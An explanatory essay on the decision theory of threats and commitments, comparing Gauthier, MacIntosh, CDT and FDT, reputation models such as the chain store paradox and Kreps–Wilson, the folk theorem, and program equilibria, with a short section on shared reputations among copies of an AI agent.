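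| Case | Carry out the commitment | Back out | Never have made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | help each other | get help, give none | harvest alone |
| Toxin | a million and a day's illness | a million | nothing |
| Lane | no usable lane | maintain it alone | maintain it alone |
| Challenger defects | −14 | −10 | −10 |

In the harvest and toxin cases, backing out looks best at the last moment, but carrying out the commitment is still better than never having made it, so Gauthier would drink the toxin. In the lane case and the game between challenger and defender, carrying out the commitment is worse than both backing out and never having made it. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent wouldn't carry out such a threat. An agent that knows this about itself can't sincerely make the threat either.

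In 1984, Gauthier had judged a threat by its prospects when the agent made it, and his version of the harvest story shows the appeal of this approach. Mutual help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. An unconditional assurance is therefore worth 6.4 to him, but if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him with 0 instead of 5. Promising to help only if he is lucky wouldn't work, because the neighbor would then expect 8 from helping him and 9 from not helping. He can therefore get her help if he goes by his original expectations, but not if he applies the new test.

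Gauthier objects that a failed threat gives the agent new information. When the agent made the threat, he thought it was his best course of action. He now knows it wasn't, even if his estimate of the odds was reasonable, and he would be ignoring that knowledge if he carried out the threat anyway. Someone who keeps an ordinary assurance, such as a promise to return a neighbor's help, has made no such discovery, because the neighbor helped as he had hoped.

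This is a substantial argument, but a supporter of the 1984 view can accept that the agent has new information and deny that it matters, because the agent knew all along that the threat might fail and intended to carry it out in that case.

### Threats as part of a policy

Gauthier doesn't rule out all threats. Near the end of the paper, he considers a firm with a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. In a given case, retaliating may cost the firm more than it gains, even after counting effects on its reputation. But the firm should compare retaliating with never having had the policy, and the policy may have brought benefits that outweigh this one loss.

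This can reverse the result in the game. Suppose the defender's policy covers ten separate challengers, all of whom would otherwise have defected, and it deters nine. Without the policy, the defender would have lost 100 units. With it, the defender loses only the 14 from retaliating against the tenth, so retaliating passes Gauthier's test. The policy reduces the defender's losses if it deters more than two-sevenths of defections, the same threshold as in the FDT calculation. Gauthier's test differs from that calculation in that the agent applies it when it has to act, counting the benefits it has already had as well as those it still expects.

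A causal decision theorist won't find this persuasive. The defender has already saved 90 units on the first nine challengers and will keep them even if it acquiesces to the tenth. Its total loss would then be 10 instead of 14. Gauthier answers that an agent who planned to acquiesce would never really have had the policy.

Gauthier makes an exception for "apocalyptic" threats, which would require the agent to bring disaster on itself if they failed. Such a threat may look worthwhile in advance because the chance of failure is so small. But if it does fail, carrying it out would be irrational, because the loss would exceed everything the agent could have gained from its whole policy of making threats. A rational agent therefore can't sincerely make such a threat, even when doing so would have saved it from serious misfortune. Gauthier accepts this consequence. He thinks no account of rational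 choice can guarantee that an agent's acts look best from every point in time.

### Can the agent just change its mind?

MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that neither of Gauthier's theories supports keeping commitments. Suppose it was best for the defender to be disposed to retaliate because of how that disposition would affect the challenger. Once the challenger has defected, the disposition can no longer affect her, so the best disposition for the defender to adopt now is to acquiesce. If acts are rational when they follow from the disposition it is best to have, acquiescing is rational. The farmer whose neighbor has already helped him can reason the same way. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem.

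Gauthier replied in correspondence that an agent whose commitments would revert never had the most advantageous disposition. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks that nothing in Gauthier's theories prevents the reversion if the agent's desires stay the same. One possible answer is that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. Andreou discusses this approach in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*.

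MacIntosh also thinks the 1994 theory contradicts itself. An agent could have itself brainwashed into wanting revenge, which would make its threats sincere. The theory requires this because it would benefit the agent, yet it also forbids the resulting threats. This objection seems weaker because, by MacIntosh's own description, the new desires would make those threats rational under Gauthier's standard.

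MacIntosh proposes that the agent revise its desires before making the commitment. The defender should come to prefer retaliating in exactly those cases where it had to commit to retaliation to deter the challenger. If the challenger then defects, the defender retaliates because it wants to, and it has no reason to change its desires back, since that would prevent it from doing what it now wants. This is the same as Lewis's implanted desire, except that MacIntosh thinks the revised desires are fully the agent's own. However, the defender still ends up with −14 by the original payoffs.

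### Where FDT fits in

FDT agrees with Gauthier's 1984 view that the defender should retaliate after a one-off threat has failed. Schwarz points out that FDT closely resembles the theory in Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention. But FDT and Gauthier give different reasons for retaliating. As Gauthier restates his old view, the agent asks whether it was right to form its earlier intention. Under FDT, the defender should retaliate even if it never thought about retaliation before the defection, because the challenger's prediction depended on the decision the defender is now making.

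For the same reason, the reversion problem doesn't arise within FDT. The defender makes the same calculation whenever it decides, rather than adopting a disposition and reconsidering it later, and that calculation doesn't take the defection as settled. If it considered switching to CDT after the defection, it would have to take into account the challengers who would have foreseen the switch.

The theories differ most over apocalyptic threats. Suppose that retaliating lowers the defender's payoff by an extra 10,000 units instead of 4, and that the challenger's predictions are 99.99% accurate. A policy of retaliating then has an expected value of about −1, compared with about −10 for acquiescing. But if the challenger mistakenly defects, the defender must choose between −10,010 for retaliating and −10 for acquiescing.

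| View | One encounter, retaliating costs 4 | Same cost, but the policy deterred nine others | One encounter, retaliating costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | acquiesce | acquiesce | acquiesce |
| Gauthier 1984 | retaliate | retaliate | retaliate |
| Gauthier 1994 | acquiesce | retaliate | acquiesce |
| FDT | retaliate | retaliate | retaliate |

MacAskill's "Bomb" case is an extreme example of the same thing. In Elias Schmied's version, from the blog post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there only because he predicted that she would take the right-hand box on seeing it, and he is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. FDT recommends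 taking the bomb, because someone with that policy will almost always find the left-hand box empty and have no glitter to clean up. Many people regard this as a decisive objection to FDT. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, she could take the glitter, because carrying out a plan to take the bomb would leave her far worse off than if she had never had the plan.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz makes the same complaint about a case with much smaller stakes. Someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well, though not infallibly, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will happen again. FDT advises the victim to refuse, as it does in mechanical blackmail. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane. The victim has already received the demand and can no longer avoid it. Similarly, once the challenger has defected, the defender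 can't choose to have her respect it.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Several FDT supporters replied in the comments on Schwarz's post. One says the case is impossible because a victim who follows FDT could never receive the demand. That is true only if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, and Schwarz's blackmailer makes mistakes. Another says that if the blackmailer sometimes makes demands regardless of what the victim would do, FDT recommends paying when the demand is small enough. Schwarz agrees but notes that if the blackmailer is reliable enough, FDT still recommends refusing to pay even $1.

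A more interesting reply is that the victim doesn't know whether it is real. A commenter quotes this reply from dxu, a user of LessWrong, the web forum where much of the discussion of FDT takes place. The blackmailer has to imagine the victim's reaction before deciding whether to send the demand, and the "victim" who is now deciding might exist only in that prediction. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. Dxu's reply has some force if the challenger predicts by running a detailed simulation, because a simulated defender might have the same experiences as the real one. Retaliating in the simulation would then cause the challenger to respect the real defender, so even a CDT defender could have a reason to retaliate. If the challenger just makes an educated guess, there is no simulated defender, and Schwarz seems to be right.

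Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it do better. Schwarz objects that this depends on how one measures success. Against challengers who are 90% accurate, FDT defenders lose 1.4 on average and CDT defenders lose 9. But among defenders who suffer a defection and must decide whether to retaliate, those who follow CDT lose 10 each and those who follow FDT lose 14. Schwarz thinks the second comparison is closer to the right test, because a theory of choice should be judged by how well agents do in the situations they face, however those situations came about. FDT's supporters think that avoiding bad situations is part of choosing well. Both sides accept the figures but disagree about which comparison should be used to judge a theory.

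Schwarz says that FDT could lose even on the measure that favors it if someone punishes agents for following it. A commenter replies that the same is true of any decision theory. That seems fair, so neither side can claim its theory does best in every environment.

Schwarz raises a different worry with his "Procreation" case, in which a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz concludes that under FDT the man should have children, and so has a much worse life than a man who follows CDT. One commenter objects that the comparison is unfair, because the CDT agent's existence never depended on his decision. Another argues that the father can't have faced the same choice,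 because the father's existence didn't depend on his decision in the same way. Schwarz replies that the man only has to *believe* that his father faced it. The case shows that an FDT agent has to consider more than its own character. A defender whose ancestors used the same procedure in similar conflicts might have to consider how retaliating would have affected them.

Finally, Schwarz argues that nobody needs FDT to get the benefits of deterrence. An engineer could build a CDT agent that values revenge at more than 4 units. It would retaliate, and challengers who knew this would be deterred. A commenter objects that this abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for achieving them. A simple taste for revenge would also make the agent retaliate against the thief who picks houses by rolling a die, whom an FDT defender would let go. The engineer could make the agent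 value revenge only against challengers who had predicted its behavior, but would then have to work out in advance much of what FDT is supposed to calculate.

### A theory of commitment?

Schmied's post suggests that the two sides have been answering different questions. Decision theory is about which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" is about how we should bind our future selves to be irrational. Everyone agrees that a person who could bind herself in advance to refuse a blackmailer should do so. She might go further and make a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit herself to. Schmied calls this the "great commitment" and argues that someone who keeps it will act as FDT recommends. But she doesn't have to claim that refusing or retaliating is *rational*. She does it out of loyalty to her past self, a little like getting up early because she told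 herself to the night before.

This view is very close to Lewis's position that the defender is right to commit to retaliating, but that retaliating is still irrational when the time comes. A commenter compares it to the difference between judging each act by its consequences and judging rules by theirs, and says that the best procedure to have doesn't always produce the rational act. Schmied replies that FDT's supporters make the stronger claim that the act itself is correct, and agrees with them. Schmied's *Decision theory and metaphysics* starts from commitment theory and then defends the metaphysical claims that the stronger position needs.

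Wei Dai, whose updateless decision theory was a forerunner of FDT, objects that the compromise concedes too much. Before accepting that people should make their future selves irrational, Dai wants to rule out the simpler account that they should always do what is rational. Schmied suggests that rationality could have two facets, one for choices and one for commitments. Whether this is more than a change of wording depends on what the defender should do when the two conflict, as they do after a defection. Another commenter says that an agent who ends up in the bad situation should stop following FDT. But a defender who plans to do this has not made the commitment, and a good predictor will notice.

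The two readings can also lead to different acts if the prediction came before the commitment. The uncontroversial reason to make a commitment is that it will affect what others do later. Suppose a challenger copies the defender's program in May, and the defender considers in June which commitments to make. If it considers only what committing will cause, it has no reason to make a commitment that covers a challenger who already has her copy. An FDT defender would cover her, because what she finds in the copy depends on what the defender decides in June. Schmied thinks this makes no difference for humans, since nobody has predicted them in enough detail. It would make a difference for the program, because the challenger could run her copy forward, find that the defender was going to exempt her, and defect safely.

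## How far reputation makes retaliation pay

In the cases that philosophers argue about, the defender meets one challenger and nobody else learns what the defender did. Most defenders will meet other challengers, some of whom will have heard what happened to the last one. Retaliating can then cause later challengers not to defect. This is the ordinary reason for retaliating that Lewis set aside, and a CDT defender can act on it. Its strength depends on how many later challengers there are, what they see and how they interpret it.

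### Retaliation as an investment

Suppose a new challenger arrives every period, and no period is known to be the last. Each challenger knows the defender's whole record, respects a defender that has retaliated against every defection, and defects against one that has ever acquiesced. After a defection, retaliating lowers the defender's payoff by 4 units now, while acquiescing lowers it by 10 units in every later period.

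Let δ be the weight the defender gives to the next period compared with this one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that no next period will come. Losing 10 units in every later period is then as bad as losing 10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + …, or 10δ/(1 − δ), now. Two things can make this loss smaller. In some periods, nobody may be in a position to defect, so let *m* be the chance that a would-be defector turns up. The later challengers may also never find out what the defender did, so let *o* be the chance that they do. Retaliating pays if

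4 ≤ 10 · *m* · *o* · δ/(1 − δ)

| Chance of a challenge each period (*m*) | Chance that later challengers find out (*o*) | Lowest δ at which retaliating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The quantity *m* · *o* · δ/(1 − δ) is the average number of later defections that retaliating prevents, with distant ones counting for less. Retaliating is worthwhile if this number is at least the cost of retaliating divided by the loss from a defection. Here that ratio is 4/10, so a 40% chance of preventing one more defection is enough. If retaliating cost 90 units instead of 4, it would have to prevent nine later defections, and if it cost 10,000, it would have to prevent a thousand.

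Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, prove that these strategies form an equilibrium when everyone sees everything and δ is high enough, here above 0.286. They also allow for challengers who would defect even when certain of retaliation. By their formula, δ must be at least 0.57 if half of all challengers are like this. If more than five-sevenths are, retaliating isn't worthwhile however patient the defender is. The same limit applied to a defender that could physically bind itself.

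But the calculation assumes that the challengers follow a particular rule. Milgrom and Roberts point out that the open-ended game has another equilibrium, in which every challenger defects regardless of the record and the defender never retaliates. If the challengers follow that rule, retaliating does not deter them, so a CDT defender acquiesces, however patient it is.

### The chain store paradox

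Reputation seems unable to make retaliation worthwhile when everyone knows which encounter is the last. Suppose a chain store has branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can either start a price war, at a loss, or share the market. One would expect the chain to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

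Suppose the defender faces 20 challengers in turn. No challengers remain after the twentieth, so the defender would acquiesce to her, and she defects. The nineteenth challenger knows that nothing the defender does to her can affect the twentieth encounter. The defender therefore has no reason to retaliate against her either, and she defects too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier challenger, so all 20 defect and the defender loses 200 units.

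Selten (1974) called this disagreement between plausible behavior and game theory "disturbing" in *The Chain Store Paradox*, a working paper published in a journal in 1978. He thought that explaining actual behavior would require a theory of limited rationality. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, asks what the 101st of 1,000 challengers should do if the first 100 all defected and met with retaliation. By backward induction, she should still defect because it predicts no retaliation, even though that prediction has just failed 100 times in a row.

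Milgrom and Roberts trace the problem to the assumption that the challengers are certain of the defender's payoffs, certain that the other challengers are certain, and so on. No amount of retaliation can therefore make them doubt that the defender will acquiesce next time.

### A one percent doubt

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and a companion paper by Milgrom and Roberts drop this assumption. In both models, the challengers see a small chance that the defender is a *commitment type*, which retaliates even when this leaves it worse off. It makes no difference to the challengers whether such a defender has a bad temper, a binding contract or an unusual theory of rationality. An ordinary defender can then gain by behaving like a commitment type, even if it would never retaliate in a single encounter.

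Kreps and Wilson rescale the payoffs so that acquiescing is worth 0 to the defender and retaliating −1. On that scale, the challenger's respect is worth *a*, which here is 10/4, or 2.5. For the challenger, a defection that goes unpunished is worth *b* and one that meets retaliation *b* − 1, so *b* is 5/13, the same as the chance of retaliation needed to deter her. If *n* encounters remain, including her own, she respects the defender when the chance that it is a commitment type exceeds *b* multiplied by itself *n* times:

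| Encounters left, including this one | Chance of a commitment type needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.5% |
| 2 | 14.8% |
| 3 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.84% |
| 10 | 0.007% |

If the challengers initially see a 1% chance that the defender is a commitment type, they all respect the defender while five or more encounters remain.

The powers of 5/13 come from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The last challenger knows that only a commitment type would retaliate against her, so she is undecided when the chance of a commitment type is 5/13. The next-to-last challenger is undecided when the overall chance of retaliation, counting both types of defender, is 5/13. If the defender retaliates against her, the revised chance of a commitment type is the earlier chance divided by 5/13. For the revised chance to be 5/13, which leaves the last challenger undecided,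 the earlier chance must have been 5/13 × 5/13, or 14.8%. Each additional encounter multiplies the required chance by 5/13.

If challengers initially see a 1% chance that the defender is a commitment type, even an ordinary defender would be certain to retaliate while at least six encounters remain. The challengers therefore don't defect, so the defender never has to retaliate, and the chance of a commitment type stays at 1%. With five encounters left, an ordinary defender would retaliate 45% of the time, and the possibility of a commitment type raises the overall chance of retaliation to 46%, which is still enough to deter. With four left, the overall chance falls to 18%, so the challenger defects. If the defender acquiesces, it reveals that it is ordinary, and the last three challengers also defect. If it retaliates, the chance that it is a commitment type rises to 5.7%, which leaves the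 next challenger exactly indifferent about whether to defect.

An ordinary defender has to be unpredictable in these last encounters. If it always retaliated, challengers would learn nothing about its type from seeing it retaliate, and the 1% chance that it is a commitment type would be too low to deter those who remain. If it always gave in, a single act of retaliation would prove that it was a commitment type and deter everyone left, so it would do better to retaliate. In equilibrium, a challenger who would do equally well either way respects the defender 40% of the time. A 40% chance of saving 10 units is worth 4, which is what the defender loses by retaliating, so it is willing to do either. Milgrom and Roberts get a similar pattern without randomizing, by supposing that defenders differ in how much they lose by retaliating and that challengers can't see how much. Defenders who lose little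 then retaliate, and the others give in.

In this equilibrium, an ordinary defender loses 40 units on average, whether it faces 5 challengers or 500. Without the 1% doubt, it would lose 50 units against 5 challengers and 5,000 against 500. Kreps and Wilson show that every sequential equilibrium leads to the same play, provided that challengers never take retaliation as a sign of weakness. Sequential equilibrium is a version of subgame perfection for games with hidden information. If δ is below 0.286, however, an ordinary defender cares too little about the future to retaliate, and it acquiesces the first time someone defects, just as in the open-ended game.

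Every challenger can even know that the defender is ordinary, as long as they aren't sure what the others know. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two challengers that also works with the payoffs used here. Three situations are equally likely:

- The defender is a commitment type.
- The defender is ordinary, but the second challenger can't tell.
- The defender is ordinary, and the second challenger knows it.

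The first challenger knows which situation they are in, but an ordinary defender knows only that it is ordinary. If the first challenger defects and the defender acquiesces, the second challenger will certainly defect. If the defender retaliates, there is an even chance that the second challenger can't tell which type it is. She would then put the chance of a commitment type at 50% and respect it. The defender loses 4 units by retaliating but gets an even chance of avoiding a loss of 10, so it retaliates. The first challenger foresees this and respects the defender, even though she knows it is ordinary and it knows that she knows.

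Kreps and Wilson also consider a single challenger who keeps coming back and who may herself be unyielding, meaning that she would defect even if certain of retaliation. Both sides now have a reputation to protect, so they fight a war of attrition, each taking losses in the hope that the other will give up first. With the payoffs used here, the defender has the advantage because it loses 4 by fighting a round and gains 10 by winning one, whereas the challenger loses 8 and gains 5. In a simplified, continuous-time version of their model, if each side sees a 1% chance that the other is unyielding, the challenger backs down immediately about 97% of the time. The two would be evenly matched if the chance that she is unyielding were about 32% and the defender's were still 1%.

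It is harder to show that real firms retaliate for this reason. Milgrom and Roberts mention British and American government studies from the early twentieth century that found shipping companies using "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals. They admit it is difficult to tell whether the companies meant to deter future rivals or only to beat the current one.

### Getting punishers to punish

The results so far concern a defender that meets a series of challengers, each of whom cares only about her own encounter. When the same parties keep meeting, they can all punish one another, and many more outcomes become possible. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it was widely known in the field before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove a strong version. A player's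 reservation value is the lowest payoff that the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. If a game repeats forever and the players are patient enough, any achievable outcome that gives everyone more than their reservation value can result from a subgame perfect equilibrium. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that their payoffs can vary independently.

This is hard to prove because punishing may hurt the punisher. In earlier proofs by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley and by Ariel Rubinstein, players threaten to punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this can fail if players care less about the distant future. In their example, a punisher loses 2 units a round while the wrongdoer gets 0. Each new threat therefore has to be harsher than the last, and eventually even an endless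 punishment isn't harsh enough, because its later rounds count for too little.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, each side punishes the other for a fixed period by doing whatever most limits the other's payoff, and any departure from the punishment restarts the period. Both then return to the good outcome, so each has a reason to complete the punishment. With three or more players, those who carried out the punishment also receive slightly higher payoffs for the rest of the game than they would have received had they been at fault. A CDT agent can follow such a strategy without any special commitment to its threats, because at every step punishing causes a better future than refusing.

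### Would they rather renegotiate?

One objection to these equilibria is that both sides may prefer to call off the punishment. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Suppose any defection leads to mutual defection forever. After a defection, each player gets 0 in every round when they could both be getting 2. Either could suggest starting afresh, and the other would gain by agreeing. But if both expect to do this, the threat of permanent defection no longer deters either of them from defecting.

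The players can avoid this problem by choosing a punishment that benefits the victim. After a defection, the defector could cooperate for one round while the victim defects, before both return to cooperating. The victim gets 3 in that round instead of 2, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. The defector gained 1 by defecting and loses 3 in the punishment round, which is enough to deter defection if δ is at least 1/3. Game theorists call such agreements renegotiation-proof.

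The objection that a defender would rather skip costly retaliation has less force when the defender is protecting its reputation with later challengers. If it acquiesces today, they will defect and gain 5 units each. The defender would like them to overlook its lapse, but they have nothing to gain from that.

The current challenger has a reason to bargain. Retaliation would leave her with −8 instead of 5, so she should be willing to pay up to 13 units to avoid it. If she pays more than 5, she loses more than she gained by defecting, and later challengers who see the settlement have no reason to copy her. In that case, the threat of retaliation deters them by securing compensation. If she pays less than 5, she still profits from defecting, and the settlement encourages others to do the same.

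### Bad equilibria

The folk theorem applies to bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the running game, the challenger can guarantee herself 0 by respecting the defender, while the defender can guarantee itself only −10, by acquiescing every time. So if the same two agents meet indefinitely, almost any outcome between constant peace and constant plunder can be stable.

For example, suppose the challenger defects in nine rounds out of ten and leaves the defender alone in the tenth. If the defender retaliates in any of the nine rounds, the challenger defects in every round from then on. If the challenger defects in the tenth round, the defender retaliates, and if it doesn't, the challenger also defects forever. With δ above about 0.88, neither side can gain by breaking this arrangement. The defender averages −9, so this kind of threat can enforce extortion as well as deter wrongdoing, depending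 on the equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Maskin also extend their result to games with a known end. Kreps and Wilson had assumed a small chance that a player is a commitment type who always retaliates. Fudenberg and Maskin show that, by choosing which rare type to assume, a theorist can make almost any outcome of the endless game an equilibrium of a long finite one. Kreps and Wilson had suspected this and acknowledged that game theory doesn't determine which type to assume.

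In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) consider a patient defender whose challengers each care about only one encounter. They show that if the challengers give some positive probability to the defender being a type that always retaliates, a sufficiently patient ordinary defender does nearly as well in every Nash equilibrium as if it could publicly commit to retaliating. This holds whatever other types the challengers consider possible.

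Wolitzky gives a short proof, illustrated here with the running game's numbers. Suppose the defender always retaliates. A challenger defects only if she thinks the chance of retaliation is below 5/13. When the defender then retaliates, Bayes' rule multiplies the chance that it is the type that always retaliates by more than 13/5. If that chance starts at 1%, four retaliations raise it above 45%, and every later challenger respects the defender. A defender that always retaliates thus suffers at most four defections and loses at most 56 units, however long the game lasts. An ordinary defender can do the same, so no equilibrium can leave it worse off than that. Once δ is above about 0.73, this loss is smaller than that from losing 10 units every period.

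Levine and Fudenberg warn that the theorem needs modifying when players move in turn, because onlookers may never see what a player *would* have done. This matters little here, because the defender only wants challengers to respect it, and it gets that even though a challenger who respects it learns nothing about it. The problem is worse for a restaurant with a bad reputation, which can't show that it has improved if nobody eats there.

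The prediction is less secure if the challengers are also patient. Wolitzky explains that however often a player repeats an act, a long-lived opponent may still refuse to give in because she fears the player will switch to something worse once she does. That fear has no basis in the running game, where certain retaliation already holds the challenger to 0, the lowest payoff the defender can force on her. A defender much more patient than the challenger can therefore still rely on its reputation. If they are equally patient, the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

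Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, describes a further limit. A player's reputation can't last forever if others see only imperfect signs of what the player does. Suppose later challengers hear rumors about the defender that are usually accurate. Once the defender has a strong reputation, one bad rumor barely damages it, so an ordinary defender will sometimes acquiesce to avoid losing the 4 units. Eventually these lapses produce enough bad rumors for the challengers to learn that the defender is ordinary. Wolitzky notes that reputations can last if there is always a small chance that a new type has replaced the player, as when a firm changes managers. The challengers then never become certain of the defender's type, and a defender that has lost its reputation can rebuild it.

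### Where reputation runs out

With the payoffs used here, all of these arguments require retaliation to prevent at least 0.4 later defections on average. In several kinds of conflict it prevents fewer, often none, and the theories disagree again.

The simplest case where reputation gives no reason to retaliate is an encounter that the defender knows to be its last. Even in Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary defender always acquiesces in that encounter, whatever it has done before. An FDT defender may still retaliate if the challenger predicted what it would decide in this encounter. The defender's record may not be a good basis for that prediction, because it shows only what the defender did while it still had a reputation to protect.

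Retaliation that nobody else sees has no effect on a reputation either. A CDT defender also has no reason to care whether it really retaliates, as long as later challengers believe it did. If it could stage a convincing show of retaliation by giving up 1 unit, it would prefer that to losing 4 units by really retaliating. An FDT defender that is trying to influence the current challenger's prediction can't substitute a show, because the challenger won't fear a response that does her no harm.

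Kreps and Wilson remark that reputation is powerful partly because it is so easy to lose, but a defender that has acquiesced may be able to return under a new name. If challengers treat newcomers as well as they treat anyone else, the defender loses 10 units by acquiescing and changing its name, and 14 by retaliating. It will retaliate to protect its old name only if taking a new one would lose it at least 4 units. That loss might come from a registration fee, or from the defections a newcomer suffers before challengers believe it will fight back. The challenger's name matters less, because retaliation in this game harms her immediately. It would matter if the punishment were a boycott, which she could escape by changing her name.

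A single decisive conflict, such as the nuclear attack in Kavka's paradox, leaves no later challengers to deter, so reputation can't justify ruinous retaliation.

Finally, the defender may not survive to benefit. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games in which the players' actions can permanently end the relationship, as when a crisis topples a central bank. It shows that the game may end before a reputation has time to form, so almost nothing definite follows without strong assumptions about how exit happens. In the running game, a defender with a δ of 0.5 prevents one later defection on average by retaliating, which is worth 10 units. If retaliating also carried a 70% risk of destroying the defender, that benefit would fall to 3 units, less than the 4 units the defender loses by retaliating, even before counting the harm of being destroyed.

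### One record for many copies

A reputation can also belong to a name, rather than to one continuing individual as the last two limits assume. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, distinguished the identity that carries a reputation from the person or group behind it at any given time. A firm's owner who is about to retire may still retaliate against a cheat, because the next owner will pay more for a firm with a good name.

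CDT and FDT diverge further for AI agents. An instance of an AI model may exist only for a single task, and its operator can easily run it again under another name. If the instance cares only about its own task, it gives no weight to anything afterward, so δ is zero and a CDT instance acquiesces.

However, what one copy does is evidence about all the others. Suppose 1,000 copies of the same defender are each about to meet one would-be defector, and each of these challengers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of hearing what a particular copy did. If challengers respect the defender after hearing of retaliation and defect after hearing of acquiescence, retaliating prevents one defection on average. For copies that share a goal, such as the interests of the company that runs them, preventing it gains 10 units, while retaliating loses 4. The copies also build a shared reputation. In the earlier calculation,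 four surprises were enough to persuade challengers who started with a 1% doubt. Four different copies could each supply one, and every later copy would benefit.

The same link makes a shared reputation fragile. In Kreps and Wilson's model, acquiescing once proves that the defender is ordinary, and here it would expose every copy. Copies with different instructions may behave differently, though, so a sensible challenger would treat one copy's lapse as weaker evidence about the others. The operator might also replace the model but keep its name, so that the record describes a program no longer running, or run the old model under a new name that has no record. A reputation system for such agents would have to track the model, its version and the kind of instructions it was given, as well as the account name.

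With shared records, the theories can also disagree even when reputation matters. Suppose each copy cares only about its own encounter, and each challenger looks up how earlier copies responded to defection. A CDT copy that has just suffered a defection sees that retaliating would help only later copies, so it acquiesces. Every other CDT copy reasons the same way, so the record shows only acquiescence and each copy loses 10 units. An FDT copy notices that earlier copies ran the same procedure on the same kind of input, so what its challenger read in the record depends on the decision it is making now. If the procedure outputs "retaliate," the first few copies will lose 14 units each, but their record will deter defection against the rest. An FDT copy therefore retaliates as long as it can't tell that it is one of the first few.

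## Agents that can read each other's code

Reputation gives a CDT defender no reason to retaliate in its last encounter, or in one that nobody else will hear about. A defender that is a computer program may have another way to make its threat credible. A challenger who can read the program before she moves can see what it will do after a defection, so she doesn't need a record of past encounters.

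*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes what happens when all the players can read each other's code. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and then chooses an act. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player would do better by submitting a different one. The idea relies on John von Neumann's description in the 1940s of a program as both instructions and data that other programs can read.

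Tennenholtz's main example is a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate, and neither player needs a reputation. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most the payoff for mutual defection.

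### A program that retaliates

The defender in the running game can use an even simpler program:

```
if the challenger defects:
    retaliate
otherwise:
    do nothing
```

Suppose the defender submits a program, the challenger reads it and then moves, and nobody can change the program after she has read it. A CDT defender would reason as follows:

1. If I submit a program that acquiesces, she will see that defecting gets her 5 and respecting gets her 0. She will defect, and I will get −10.
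2. If I submit the program that retaliates, she will see that defecting gets her −8. She will respect me, and I will get 0.
3. She hasn't read anything yet, so my choice of program will cause her to do one or the other.
4. I should therefore submit the program that retaliates.

Backward induction gives the same result. In the original game, the threat failed because the defender still had a decision to make after the defection. Here the defender decides before the challenger does, and after a defection the program runs without any further decision by the defender.

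Only the challenger needs to be able to read the defender's code, since the defender's program acts after seeing her move. If she may misread the code, the calculation is the same as FDT's after a defection, so a CDT defender choosing a program in advance also needs her accuracy to exceed 0.583.

The outcome depends on the order in which the two sides submit their programs. If they submit simultaneously, "always defect" and "always acquiesce" also form a program equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing only its own program. A challenger who could submit first would have her own reason to commit, which can lead to a race to commit first.

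### What commitments can achieve

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can support any outcome the players can reach by randomizing independently, as long as each player gets at least their reservation value. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. The programs play the agreed outcome if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to their reservation value. This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but the players meet only once. Fudenberg and Maskin had to find a way to give punishers a reason to punish. Tennenholtz's result avoids this difficulty because a program punishes whenever it is written to, even if this harms the player who submitted it.

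*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to *commitment devices* in general. A device is anything that chooses a player's act in response to the other player's device, such as a program, a contract or a lawyer known to be tough. It has to respond to the other device, not to the act that device chooses. If devices could respond to acts, two shops could each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, and no pair of prices would satisfy both advertisements.

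They prove that every two-player game with finitely many strategies has a set of devices that can produce, in equilibrium, any achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least their reservation value. The devices are voluntary, meaning that either player can ignore them and play the original game, and the other player's device cannot respond to that player's choice.

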